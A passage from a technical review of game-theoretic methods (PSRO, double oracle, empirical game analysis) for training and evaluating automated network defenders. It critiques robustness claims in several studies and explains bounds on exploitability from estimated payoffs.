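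Another remedy is to train several responders and keep the best. Each one's gain is a lower bound on the best possible gain, so the largest is the most informative. Martin and Sandholm (2025) do this in *ApproxED* for games with continuous actions, using ten candidate responses per player. They found that training only the current best candidate could fail, because one candidate sometimes took over and the others never improved. Their method therefore trains all of them and gives more weight to the better ones. Training several responders helps only to the extent that they differ. In the four-asset game, ten attackers that never consider B would all gain zero, so it may be better to vary the learning algorithms, starting points or descriptions of the network than to train ten copies of the same learner.

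Researchers can also reward a response for differing from the policies already in the pool. Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish behavioural diversity, where the new policy acts differently, from response diversity, where it gets different payoffs against the same opponents. But a different policy isn't always useful. In round 3, a strike on D would be just as new as a strike on B, but it would earn less than the strikes the attacker already has. In the Goofspiel table, a bonus for behavioural diversity helped with three meta-solvers and slightly hurt with the equilibrium one. The bonus also changes what the learner maximises, so an analyst should leave it out when calculating the gain.

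### Responders written as code

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that writes each policy as a Python program. The model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) receives the rules of the game, the programming interface, and either the code of the current opponents or a summary of how they play. The simplest version adds the model's first program directly to the pool. A second version tests the program against the opponent's mixture and has the model revise it if it loses, up to ten times. A third uses AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly modifies many programs in parallel and favours those with the highest scores.

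The researchers tested this approach on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and 100-hand matches of Leduc poker. In poker, the final mixture from PSRO with reinforcement learning lost 58.4 on average against its worst opponent in a fixed test set. The three code-writing versions lost 19.6, 9.8 and 4.4, in the order described above. In rock-paper-scissors, the corresponding loss was 423 with reinforcement learning and 25 with AlphaEvolve. The simplest version needed information about its opponents in that game, losing 614 against its worst opponent without it and 67 when given summaries.

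These losses are a weak measure of exploitability. The test set for poker had only three opponents: one that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and one that plays an equilibrium strategy for a single hand. The worst losses came against the equilibrium player, but an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses each throw a third of the time, but would lose every round to one who always plays paper. The figure of 4.4 is again a lower bound, and nobody trained an opponent to beat the final mixture.

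The second version also has a lenient stopping rule. It accepts any program that doesn't lose to the current mixture, and in a symmetric zero-sum game a program can do that by matching the policies already in the pool. The equivalent rule would accept another strike on C in round 3 of the four-asset game. AlphaEvolve keeps searching for higher scores, so its failure to find an improvement would be more informative.

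Code has the advantage that people can read it. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds and uses this to calculate whether a raise is worthwhile. A reader can see which habits the program exploits and perhaps think of an attack it doesn't include. Hennes and colleagues tested code only as a replacement for reinforcement learning, but an analyst could use both, since two such different searches are less likely to miss the same attack.

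It is uncertain how well this would work for network intrusions. The language model's training data probably included material about rock-paper-scissors strategies, although the model still had to respond to the particular programs in the pool. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can handle games with very large observations, where descriptions of the situation and opponents may not fit into a prompt.

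### Equilibrium in general-sum games

In a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, a player still can't gain by being the only one to switch strategies, but the starting pools can affect which equilibrium double oracle finds. This happens in a simple ransom game where an attacker decides whether to attack and the defender commits in advance to paying or refusing.

| | Defender pays | Defender refuses |
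|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attacker 2, defender −2 | Attacker −1, defender −5 |
| Stay away | Attacker 0, defender 0 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender pays. In the other, the defender's policy is to refuse, so the attacker stays away. Suppose the attacker's pool starts with "stay away". If the defender's pool starts with "refuse", double oracle stops at once and reports that the defender loses nothing. If the defender's pool starts with "pay", the attacker adds "attack" and double oracle stops with the defender losing 2. Both runs use exact oracles and correctly report an exploitability of 0.

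In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, but that isn't true of this game. If the defender refuses, as in the second equilibrium, while the attacker attacks, as in the first, the defender loses 5. A report of a general-sum result should therefore state which equilibrium the meta-solver returned and, ideally, whether other starting pools lead to different ones.

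Finding an equilibrium is also harder. Lanctot and colleagues note that the problem is PPAD-complete even for the small restricted game, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Some versions of PSRO therefore aim for a correlated equilibrium, which is easier to compute. A mediator draws a plan for all players and tells each only its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. This makes sense for players who can share a signal, such as drivers at a traffic light, but it is less clear what signal a defender and an intruder would share.

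Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, instead use α-Rank, which gives a unique answer and works better with many players. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that this version of PSRO converges to a set of strategies among which play would keep moving in the long run. It may not converge to a Nash equilibrium, so a defender who adopts the reported mixture can't be sure an attacker wouldn't gain by switching strategies.

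## Network defence games solved with these methods

*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) applies double oracle to the problem of security teams receiving more alerts than they can investigate. The defender chooses which alerts to investigate, and the attacker chooses which attacks to run within a fixed budget. Reinforcement learning serves as the oracle for both sides. In the same year, other researchers applied the approach to moving target defence, where the defender keeps changing a system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

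More ambitious studies model intrusions that spread through a network. A study that calls the resulting defence robust may mean any of three things:

- No attacker policy already in the pool does better against the defence than the attacker's current mixture. This follows automatically from solving the restricted game, and an analyst can check it from the payoff table alone.
- A new attacker, trained against the finished defence, does no better either. Checking this takes another training run, and the result is only as good as the training.
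- An attacker of a different kind does no better. Such an attacker might be a person, follow a script, learn by another algorithm or use techniques that the simulator does not include.

The four-asset game shows how these can differ. In round 3, no attacker policy in the pool earns more than 1.5 against the defence, but a new attacker who strikes B earns 4. The final defence holds every strike in the model to at most 2.4. But if the defender also owns a fifth asset worth 5 that the analyst left out, an attacker who finds it earns 5.

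According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), CAGE Challenge 2 scores a defender by summing its rewards against the three scripted attackers at three episode lengths. The winners of the first challenge trained one policy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third to choose between them. This is a sensible way to score well, but an intruder who behaves like neither script would still face a defence built for one of them.

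### Training new attackers

An attack graph maps how an intrusion can spread. Each node is a capability the attacker could gain, such as logging in to a server, and each edge is an exploit that leads from one capability to another. In *Stable Profiles in Simulation-Based Games via Reinforcement Learning and Statistics*, Wright (2019) solved games on two such graphs, one with 29 nodes arranged in three layers and the other with 30 nodes connected at random. A few nodes in each graph are goals. For every step the attacker holds a goal, it earns points and the defender loses points.

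Each game lasts ten steps. At every step, the defender chooses a set of nodes to defend, and the attacker chooses a set of nodes and edges to attack. Each node or edge a player chooses lowers that player's own payoff, so the game is general-sum. Defending a node removes the attacker from it. The attacker knows which nodes it holds, but the defender sees only alerts. A node the attacker holds raises an alert at least 80% of the time, and any other node raises a false alert up to 20% of the time.

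On the layered graph, the defender can choose any of 2<sup>29</sup> sets of nodes (about 537 million) at every step, which is too many for a neural network to score separately. Wright's defender instead builds its set one node at a time until it chooses to stop, so it has only 30 options at each point. The attacker builds its set in the same way.

The pools started with 50 defender policies and 8 attacker policies, all written by hand. The better defenders use the alerts to estimate where the attacker is and try to predict its next moves. In each round, Wright solved the restricted game and trained a deep Q-network for each side. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates the long-run value of each action. Training usually took 700,000 steps. A new policy joined the pool only if it beat its side's current mixture, and a run ended after a round in which neither side found an improvement.

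Nine of the ten runs ended after 21 to 70 rounds, and the tenth was still going after 82. A standard round took 21 to 32 hours, so Wright estimates that a run of 20 to 30 rounds would take 25 to 40 days. Much of that time was spent simulating each new policy 400 times against every opponent in the pool, and Lanier and colleagues try to reduce the time this takes.

The learned policies were much stronger than the hand-written ones. In one run on the random graph, the first learned attacker gained 73 points over the equilibrium of the hand-written policies, in a game where goals are worth 10 to 20 points per step. Testing the defence only against the eight original attackers would not have revealed this weakness. Some of the more sophisticated hand-written policies still appeared in later equilibria, but the simplest ones almost never did.

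Because of the stopping rule, the final defence has survived at least one attempt to train a new attacker against it. Wright warns that an unlucky random seed can make training fail and end the run too early. Wright suggests stopping only after several failed attempts per side, perhaps three to five, though the experiments stopped after one.

Wright also compared policies from different runs by pooling all those produced on the layered graph. The resulting game had 179 attacker policies and 333 defender policies, several times as many as any single run. Each learned policy could then be tested against an equilibrium opponent drawn from all the runs, which is harder than facing opponents from its own run.

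This comparison favoured a variant that Wright calls history-aware. It trains a new policy against the opponent's current mixture, then continues training against a blend of current and earlier mixtures to keep it effective against old opponents. In the pooled games, the policies from almost every history-aware run fell short of equilibrium play by less, on average, than those from any standard run. Matches between the final mixtures gave weaker evidence, as the history-aware mixture was better on all eight comparisons in three of the ten pairings and neither was clearly better in the other seven. The variant also trained for longer and kept the best of four snapshots of each network. Wright's analysis suggests that these advantages explain only part of the improvement, but the experiments needed to separate their effects would have taken too long.

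Attackers from other runs are new to a defence, but they learned to beat different defences, so they may miss weaknesses that an attacker trained against this defence would find. They also use the same learning algorithm and description of the network as the attackers the defence has already faced, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against other kinds of attacker.

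### Several learners at once

Palmer and colleagues reduce the dependence on one learning method by allowing several oracles per player. Each of the many published methods for training automated defenders can serve as an oracle in the same loop. The final mixture shows how much each method contributes once attackers have had a chance to respond. This is more informative than ranking the methods by their scores against a fixed script, because a defender with a mediocre average score may be the only one that stops a particular attack.

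More oracles mean more training, so Palmer and colleagues speed it up with potential-based reward shaping. A learner may wait a long time to find out whether an early move was useful, and shaping gives it immediate feedback. The analyst assigns each state *s* of the network a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. CyGym, for example, uses the share of machines that the attacker has compromised. At each step the attacker receives a bonus of γΦ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. Over a game of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

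∑<sub>*t*=0</sub><sup>*T*−1</sup> γ<sup>*t*</sup>[γΦ(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)] = γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>).

If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy and does not change the best response. The diversity bonuses in the previous section do not have this guarantee.

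Miles, in *AI vs. AI*, a poster from a UK defence research programme, gives results for a framework with multiple response oracles developed by BAE Systems. Miles is also a co-author of the paper by Palmer and colleagues. In CAGE Challenge 2, an attacker trained by deep reinforcement learning gained 39.52 points against the initial defence. Against the final defence, the figure was −12.50. In PrimAITE, another simulator, an attacker produced by a genetic algorithm gained 0.01938 at first and 0.0036 at the end. (The two simulators score games on different scales.)

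The poster calls these figures exploitability and describes the CAGE result as a 132% reduction. True exploitability cannot be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current mixture and gain zero. The −12.50 means training produced an attacker 12.5 points worse than the mixture it already had. The useful finding is that the same method found a large weakness in the first defence but none in the last. The size of the negative number reflects how badly the attacker's training went, so a worse learner would have produced a larger reported reduction.

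Unlike a score taken from the payoff table, these figures come from testing a newly trained attacker. But the poster lists only one type of attacker for each simulator. Also running the genetic algorithm against the final CAGE defence would have partly tested it against a different kind of attacker, and a positive gain would have shown that the reinforcement learner had missed an attack.

Miles says such tests matter for military networks because defenders may run in places where retraining them is difficult, and because their adversaries are more likely to have the resources to invent new attacks. The defence then stays fixed while the attacker continues to learn. Palmer and colleagues present their framework as a contribution to assurance. For a fixed defence, the most relevant evidence would be a list of the attackers trained against the final version and the effort put into each.

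### Larger networks

Wright's networks have about 30 nodes. CyGym, the simulator by Lanier and Vorobeychik, can represent networks of any size, although their main experiments use ten devices. The scenario imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has compromised American critical infrastructure since at least 2021. The network consists of Windows servers, including three domain controllers, which manage accounts and access for the rest. The attacker starts with 40% of the servers and five machines of its own outside the network. It can probe for more devices, exploit known vulnerabilities or wait. The defender can scan for anomalies, clean or upgrade devices, block connections, save the state of the network or restore an earlier one. Most of these actions carry a direct penalty, and several also delay the devices' normal work.

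Each player picks a set of devices as well as an action, so the number of possible moves again grows exponentially. Lanier and Vorobeychik's oracle, called DOAR, trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the long-run value of a move. For each device, the critic scores every move that targets only that device, and the oracle picks one of the five best at random, favouring higher scores. It then merges the choices for all devices into one move.

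This is much faster than scoring every combination, but it can miss moves that are valuable only together. Lanier and Vorobeychik give the example of two devices that are only slightly vulnerable separately but very valuable to attack at the same time.

The table shows the average payoff of three attackers against four defences, without zero-day exploits. The scheduled defence scans every seven days and resets the network every thirty. An attacker that does nothing still earns points from the devices it holds at the start.

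| Attacker | DOAR defence | Random defence | No defence | Scheduled defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
| Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| Inactive | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |

Against the DOAR defence, the DOAR attacker earns more than an attacker that acts at random or one that does nothing. Lanier and Vorobeychik take this, along with a similar result for the defender, as confirmation that the two mixtures form an approximate equilibrium. This is weak evidence because it shows only that the attacker would not gain by switching to either of those alternatives. A newly trained attacker would be a much harder test.

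The random attacker does better than the DOAR attacker against the scheduled defence, earning 1,044 to the DOAR attacker's 840. The DOAR attacker learned to respond to the defences in the pool, which did not include the schedule. A company that wants to test the defence it already uses should therefore train an attacker against that defence. An attacker taken from someone else's equilibrium may be a poor substitute, even after long training against strong defenders.

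The first row also shows that an equilibrium defence may do little to limit the attacker. The DOAR attacker earns slightly more against the DOAR defence than against no defence, and over a third less against the schedule. But the defender's payoff against this attacker is −14.7 with DOAR, −38.4 with no defence and −442.2 with the schedule, because scans and resets reduce that payoff so much. An organisation that cares more about keeping intruders out than the simulated defender does might reasonably prefer the schedule. In further experiments, the equilibrium defender scanned less when work became more valuable, and stopped defending altogether when the payoff penalty for defending became large enough.

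*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends the method to networks of up to 10,000 devices. Its system, MetaDOAR, adds a small neural network that ranks the devices at each step and passes only the most promising ones to DOAR. The number of devices selected grows with the logarithm of the total number of devices. MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them when little has changed. Each run had 10 to 15 double oracle iterations, and the table gives the average payoff per device over two random seeds.

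| Devices in network | Devices selected per step | DOAR | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 24.88 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.008 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.996 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR also had the highest average of the seven methods compared at every network size, although with ten devices the error bars were about half as large as the result. Some of the other methods ran out of memory or became extremely slow at 20,000 devices. These are useful engineering results, but the payoffs don't measure how robust the defences are. Lanier and Vorobeychik say they plot the average of the attacker's and defender's payoffs. The paper defines its model as a zero-sum game, in which that average is always zero, so the positive figures must come from payoffs that are not zero-sum, like those in the original CyGym. Even then, a higher average doesn't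 mean that either player is harder to exploit, because a better attacker raises one of the two payoffs and may lower the other.

The paper proves a bound on how much a player can lose by considering only the selected devices. If the player loses at most Δ at any one decision, the total loss is at most Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The paper uses γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100Δ. The proof assumes that the player knows the exact value of every move, and finding Δ would require evaluating the moves that the method was designed to skip.

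In the runs with 1,000 devices, the average equilibrium payoff levelled off after about three iterations, which Lanier and Vorobeychik read as a sign of convergence. The payoff could also have levelled off because the oracles had stopped finding improvements that exist, as when the attacker's oracle misses B in the four-asset game.

### Attackers the defence has not met

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) reduces the network to a single resource. It builds on FlipIt, a game in which two players secretly take a resource from each other. In the paper's experiments, a game has 100 steps and the defender starts as the owner. At each step a player can do nothing, give up 1 point to check who owns the resource, or give up 2 points to take it. Owning it earns 1 point per step. Neither player finds out about the other's moves without checking or taking the resource, so the defender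 has to decide how often to give up points to check or retake it when there may have been no intrusion.

Their training method, Flip-PSRO, uses only part of the PSRO loop. It trains a single defender policy against five fixed attacker scripts, and no attacker learns in response. One script takes the resource every four steps, for example, and another attacks in bursts. The defender trains against a mixture of these scripts for 200 iterations of 100 games each. After each iteration, the program tests the defender against every script and changes the mixture. In the most successful version, the defender counts as the winner of a game if it owned the resource for at least half of the game, and the mixture shifts towards scripts that the defender beats less often. Cadet and colleagues leave convergence to an equilibrium for future work.

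They then tested the defenders on seven attackers that were not in the pool. The table gives the average rewards. "Iterated best response" trains the defender against one script after another, and "uniform" gives all five scripts the same probability throughout.

| Defender | Five training attackers | Seven new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Uniform mixture | 25.8 | 27.2 |
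| Flip-PSRO, 50% ownership target | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, 70% ownership target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The claim that Flip-PSRO is twice as effective as baselines against unseen attacks is based on comparing 32.3 with 14.2. Training against a uniform mixture of all the attackers, so that the defender doesn't forget the earlier ones, already reaches 27.2, which accounts for about 70% of the improvement. Choosing the mixture more cleverly adds the rest with the 50% target, but does worse than the uniform mixture with the 70% target.

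The seven new attackers are also similar to the old ones, each following one of the training scripts with a different interval or a longer burst. These small changes sometimes had large effects. The defender with the 70% target earned 43.5 against the training script that takes the resource every four steps and 47.2 against a version that takes it every eight, but only 4.2 against one that takes it every six. The defender with the 50% target was steadier, earning 36.8, 45.9 and 29.6 against the same three attackers. Cadet and colleagues noticed that defenders generally did best when the new interval was a multiple of the old one, which suggests that the defenders had partly memorised the attackers' timing.

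So the experiment tests resistance only to slightly unfamiliar attackers. Cadet and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the finished defender, though such an attacker could have looked for this kind of weakness in the defender's timing. In a version of the game that penalised checks less, they also added earlier versions of the defender to the pool as opponents. The new defender became worse against the scripts as it adapted to its own past versions. Improving a defence against learned attackers can therefore make it worse against simple ones, and an evaluation should report results against both.

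Another way to look for unfamiliar attackers is to draw them at random, and Wright proposes a statistical test for this. The analyst chooses a probability distribution over policies, for example by varying the settings of a script, and samples from it. The number of sampled policies that beat the current one gives a confidence bound on how common such policies are. If none of 100 independent draws beats it, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that such policies make up at most about 3% of the distribution. Wright adds a correction for testing several candidate equilibria in turn, since one might pass by luck.

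Unlike a failed training run, this test provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well a learner performed. But the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, and it limits how common successful attackers are without limiting how much they gain. One policy in a million could still be devastating, and a skilled attacker would search for it instead of drawing at random. The test is therefore a useful supplement to training new attackers, but not a replacement.

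### From the simulator to a real network

Every result so far describes the game inside a simulator. If the simulator omits a technique, neither player can learn to use it or stop it, and more computation will not reveal the omission. Wright's attack graphs list every exploit in advance, and the defender's hand-written policies use the true reliability of each alert. In the Volt Typhoon scenario, an exploit always works on a device with the matching vulnerability, and PoolFlip does not model machines or exploits.

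CyGym represents zero-day exploits by giving the attacker an extra exploit drawn at random from a set of possibilities. The defender knows the set and the probabilities, but learns which exploit was drawn only when the attacker uses it. Lanier and Vorobeychik find that learning the exploit in advance helps the defender most when there are few possibilities. In practice, a zero-day may work in a way that nobody included in the set, and a defender may not notice for months that someone has used it.

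The payoffs are also a modelling choice. When Cadet and colleagues made a check cost a twentieth as much as taking the resource, instead of half as much, the best scripted defender became one that checks at every step. In CyGym, cleaning a compromised device earns the defender 0.3 points, and cleaning a healthy one costs 0.01. Few organisations could state their own costs that precisely. An analyst can address some of this uncertainty by re-solving the game with different costs and seeing whether the recommended defence changes.

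A defence may also depend on the layout of the network it trained on. Miles describes experiments with 80 artificial network configurations, generated by GPT-4 and averaging 24 computers. Defenders trained on more networks did better on networks they had never seen. These results only cover new networks, and a defence that transfers well to a new layout may still fail against a new attack.

An emulator is more realistic than a simulator because it runs actual software on virtual machines. The programme Miles describes built an emulator called CAESAR and a matching simulator. The attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating intrusions, and the defender uses real security software installed on the machines. Agents trained in the simulator have transferred successfully to the emulator, and training there was over 1,000 times faster than training in a real system.

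Researchers still compute their equilibria in simulators because of that difference in speed. At the rate Wright reports, even a modest run takes weeks, and one 1,000 times slower would take decades. A practical compromise is to solve the game in the simulator and then replay some pairs of policies from the payoff table in the emulator. If the payoffs differ, the analyst knows which parts of the table to distrust and can correct the simulator before training again. The most important policies to replay are those with high probability in the final mixtures, since errors in their payoffs can change the recommended defence. Training even one attacker directly in the emulator would be a further check, because the attacker could exploit details of the real software that the simulator simplifies.

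## Equilibria computed from estimated payoffs

Even a perfectly realistic simulator produces an imperfect payoff table, because each entry is the average of a limited number of runs. With the same pair of policies, one intrusion may succeed and the next fail. Bighashdel and colleagues note that a restricted game with measured payoffs is usually called an empirical game. PSRO solves this game as though the measurements were exact, so it finds an equilibrium of the estimated table. In the true game, one player may be able to gain by deviating from that equilibrium.

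### The standard bound

*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) gives an upper bound on that gain. If every estimated payoff is within τ of its true value for both players, an equilibrium of the estimated table is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true one, so neither player can gain more than 2τ by switching to another policy in the pool.

The proof is short. Let *u* be the attacker's true average payoff and *û* the estimate, and let *x* and *y* be the defender's and attacker's mixtures in the estimated equilibrium. The attacker's true gain from switching to policy *a* is

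*u*(*x*, *a*) − *u*(*x*, *y*) = [*û*(*x*, *a*) − *û*(*x*, *y*)] + [*u*(*x*, *a*) − *û*(*x*, *a*)] + [*û*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)].

The true gain equals the estimated gain, plus the amount by which the tests underestimate the payoff of *a*, plus the amount by which they overestimate the payoff of the attacker's current mixture. The estimated gain is at most zero because *x* and *y* are an equilibrium of the estimated table, and the two errors add at most τ each. The same argument works for the defender and doesn't require a zero-sum game.

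*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a more general version. If a player can gain at most γ by deviating in the estimated table, the true gain is at most γ + 2τ. Conversely, every true equilibrium is a 2τ-equilibrium of the estimated table. This helps in general-sum games with several equilibria, like the ransom game, because an analyst who finds all the 2τ-equilibria of the estimated table will have found every true equilibrium.

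A small τ can take a lot of simulation. Suppose the payoffs lie in a range of width *c*, the table contains *N* numbers to estimate, and each estimate averages *m* runs. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every error is at most

*c* √(ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*m*)).

The number of runs needed per entry grows only logarithmically with the size of the table, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. Tuyls and colleagues apply a similar bound to a table with three policies per player from a PSRO run on Leduc poker. Payoffs ranged from −13 to 13, and each entry averaged 100 games. To be 95% confident that no entry was off by more than 0.05, they would have needed at least 886,000 games per entry. The bound assumes the worst case, so the equilibrium computed from 100 games may be much better than the bound guarantees.

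### Testing some entries less

Progressive sampling tries to get the same guarantee from fewer runs. In *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020) simulate in rounds and stop testing a policy once the data rule it out. When searching for mixed equilibria, they drop a policy if another has a higher estimated payoff against every opposing policy, by more than twice the current margin of error. No equilibrium would include the dropped policy, so its exact payoffs don't matter.

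Whether progressive sampling reduces the number of samples needed depends on the size and structure of the game. In zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player and payoffs between −10 and 10, it reduced the number from 28.4 million to 16.9 million for a guaranteed error of 0.125. With five strategies per player, it increased the number from 540,000 to 940,000, since a round that rules nothing out is largely wasted. It also did not reduce the number in a game where two players choose when to grab a prize, because many pairs of strategies in that game have the same payoffs, so few strategies are clearly worse than others.

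Mishra and colleagues use a looser rule that also stops testing combinations unlikely to involve a best response. In some games it needed half as many simulator runs as an algorithm that stops testing an entry only when its estimate is precise enough.

These guarantees cover every equilibrium of the table, which is more than many analysts need. *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2008) describes methods of looking for an equilibrium without evaluating every entry. One of them, minimum-regret-first search, concentrates on the pairs of policies from which the players seem to gain least by switching. *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games* (Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues) focuses on measuring the largest gain from switching away from an equilibrium already found. It treats this as a bandit problem, in which an analyst divides a limited number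 of trials among options with unknown payoffs.

### Which errors matter

The 2τ bound depends on the largest error in the table, even if that error doesn't affect the result. Lanier and colleagues prove a sharper bound that weights each error in the attacker's payoffs by the probability that the defender plays the corresponding policy, because the attacker's payoff from any policy is an average over the defender's mixture. Errors against a defence that is never used don't count. The same is true for the defender's payoffs and the attacker's mixture.

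The direction of an error matters too. As the equation above shows, a player's true gain can exceed the estimated gain only if the tests underestimate the payoff of an alternative or overestimate the payoffs of policies already in that player's mixture. Lanier and colleagues therefore also give a signed bound, which lets errors in the harmless direction offset the others.

In the four-asset game, suppose D is really worth 5 but the tests score it as 1. The defender still guards A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the reported exploitability is 0. An attacker who strikes D would earn 5 instead of the equilibrium 2.4, so the true exploitability is 2.6. With correct scores, the defender would have guarded D about 35% of the time and lost 3.24 on average against the attacker's best strike.

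Suppose D is really worth 1 but the tests score it as 5. The estimated equilibrium has the attacker striking D about 32% of the time, although a strike on A or B would earn much more. The attacker could gain 0.84 by avoiding D. The defender also guards D too often, which raises its loss from a strike on A or B from 2.4 to 3.24.

If the tests score a strike on C as earning 6 instead of 0 when C is guarded, this third mistake doesn't change the equilibrium because neither player uses C. The table compares the bounds for the three mistakes. The "weighted bound" is twice the largest error after weighting by the opponent's mixture.

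| Mistake in the tests | True exploitability | 2τ bound | Weighted bound | Signed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is worth 5, scored as 1 | 2.6 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| D is worth 1, scored as 5 | 0.84 | 8 | 5.2 | 0.84 |
| Strike on guarded C earns 0, scored as 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, even the signed bound is too high, because it allows for D already looking as good as A and B. D actually looked 1.4 worse, which offset part of the error.

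Lanier and colleagues computed these bounds in 240 experiments in which they knew the true payoff table. The signed bound, with an allowance for the solver's error, was on average a quarter of the 2τ bound. But an analyst who doesn't know the true payoffs can't calculate the signed bound, because it depends on the actual errors in the estimated payoffs. Lanier and colleagues write in their conclusion that their bounds need no access to the true payoffs, but this is true only of the certificate described below, which is much looser.

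### How many entries need testing

The weighted bound also shows which entries an analyst can leave untested. To check the attacker's possible gains, the analyst needs the payoff of every attacker policy against each defender policy in the current mixture. To check the defender's gains, the analyst needs every defender policy against each attacker policy in the current mixture. If the pools contain *n<sub>D</sub>* defender and *n<sub>A</sub>* attacker policies, and the mixtures use *s<sub>D</sub>* and *s<sub>A</sub>* of them, the number of entries is

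*n<sub>D</sub>s<sub>A</sub>* + *n<sub>A</sub>s<sub>D</sub>* − *s<sub>D</sub>s<sub>A</sub>*.

The last term avoids counting the same entries twice. In the four-asset game, each player has four policies and uses two, so the number is 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 of the 16 entries. The other four entries pair a guard on C or D with a strike on C or D, and they can't affect either player's gain from leaving this equilibrium.

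An analyst can skip more of the table when the mixtures use only a small part of each pool. Wright's combined game had 333 defender and 179 attacker policies, or 59,607 entries. If each mixture used ten policies, an analyst could check the equilibrium by testing 5,020 entries, about 8% of the table. If the mixtures used most of the policies, the analyst would have to test nearly all of it.

The analyst doesn't know in advance which policies the equilibrium will use. Lanier and colleagues suggest solving the table with predicted values in the gaps, testing the entries this solution needs, and then solving again. If the mixtures change, more entries may need testing. Suppose the predicted value of D is 1 but testing shows it is 5. Both players then add D to their mixtures, and the number of entries needed rises from 12 to 15. The process stops after at most *n<sub>D</sub>* + *n<sub>A</sub>*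 rounds and never tests more than the full table.

### A certificate for incomplete tables

An analyst may have to stop before testing all these entries. The certificate of Lanier and colleagues still gives an upper bound on exploitability, by assuming that every untested alternative earns the highest possible payoff. Let *u*<sup>+</sup> be the attacker's payoff with measured values in the tested entries and the maximum payoff in the others. Apart from an allowance for noise and for the solver's own error, the attacker can gain at most

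max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*<sup>+</sup>(*x*, *a*) − *û*(*x*, *y*).

The analyst does the same for the defender and takes the larger figure. Assigning the maximum payoff to untested pairs of policies cannot underrate an alternative. To avoid overrating the current mixtures, the analyst must have tested every pair that can occur when the two mixtures are played against each other. Lanier and colleagues also describe a version that removes this requirement by using the minimum payoff for untested pairs when valuing the current mixtures.

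Suppose nobody has tested a strike on D, and its predicted payoff is 1. The equilibrium of the filled-in table is the familiar one, in which the attacker earns 2.4. For the certificate, the analyst replaces the untested payoffs with 6, the highest payoff in the game, which gives a bound of 6 − 2.4 = 3.6. If D is really worth 5, the true exploitability is 2.6, which is within the bound. To tighten the bound, the analyst need only test a strike on D against guards on A and B, because the defender uses no others.

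The analyst must know the highest possible payoff for this to work. If D could be worth 10, filling the gaps with 6 would not be safe. The analyst should also use the maximum payoff only in the final check. When Lanier and colleagues used it while solving the game, every untested policy looked attractive, so the solution kept moving to new ones. They had to test 90–97% of the table before the process ended.

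The certificate does not protect against biased tests. If an analyst tests D and the test always scores it as 1 instead of 5, the measured value replaces the maximum and the estimated gain is 0. More runs reduce the allowance for noise, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A better oracle doesn't help if it learns from the same scores. The guarantees for progressive sampling have the same limitation because they assume the simulator's samples are correct on average.

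Bias can arise when a simulator leaves out some of the damage from an intrusion, or when a judge fails to recognise successful attacks on a language model. The 2τ bound would cover such an error if the analyst knew its size. Estimating that size requires a different kind of test, such as replaying some of the pairs in an emulator, because repeating the same test can't reveal it.

Even without bias, a useful certificate takes many runs. Lanier and colleagues calculated certificates on games with 21 policies per player and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, running the simulator four times per tested entry. The certificates held in all 48 experiments, but they averaged about 0.94 on two games and 0.52 on the third. Average true exploitability was between 0.017 and 0.062. With four runs per entry, the allowance for noise alone was 0.48. This allowance is fairly large partly because the method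 chooses each test based on earlier results, so the allowance has to hold whenever the testing stops.

The table shows how many runs a certificate would take in the two games where each player mixes two policies and 80 of the 441 entries need testing.

| Exploitability certified | Runs per tested entry | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

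For comparison, testing every entry in the table four times takes 1,764 runs. An analyst can therefore find a good equilibrium with fairly few runs, but may need many times more to prove that it is good.

### Choosing the next test

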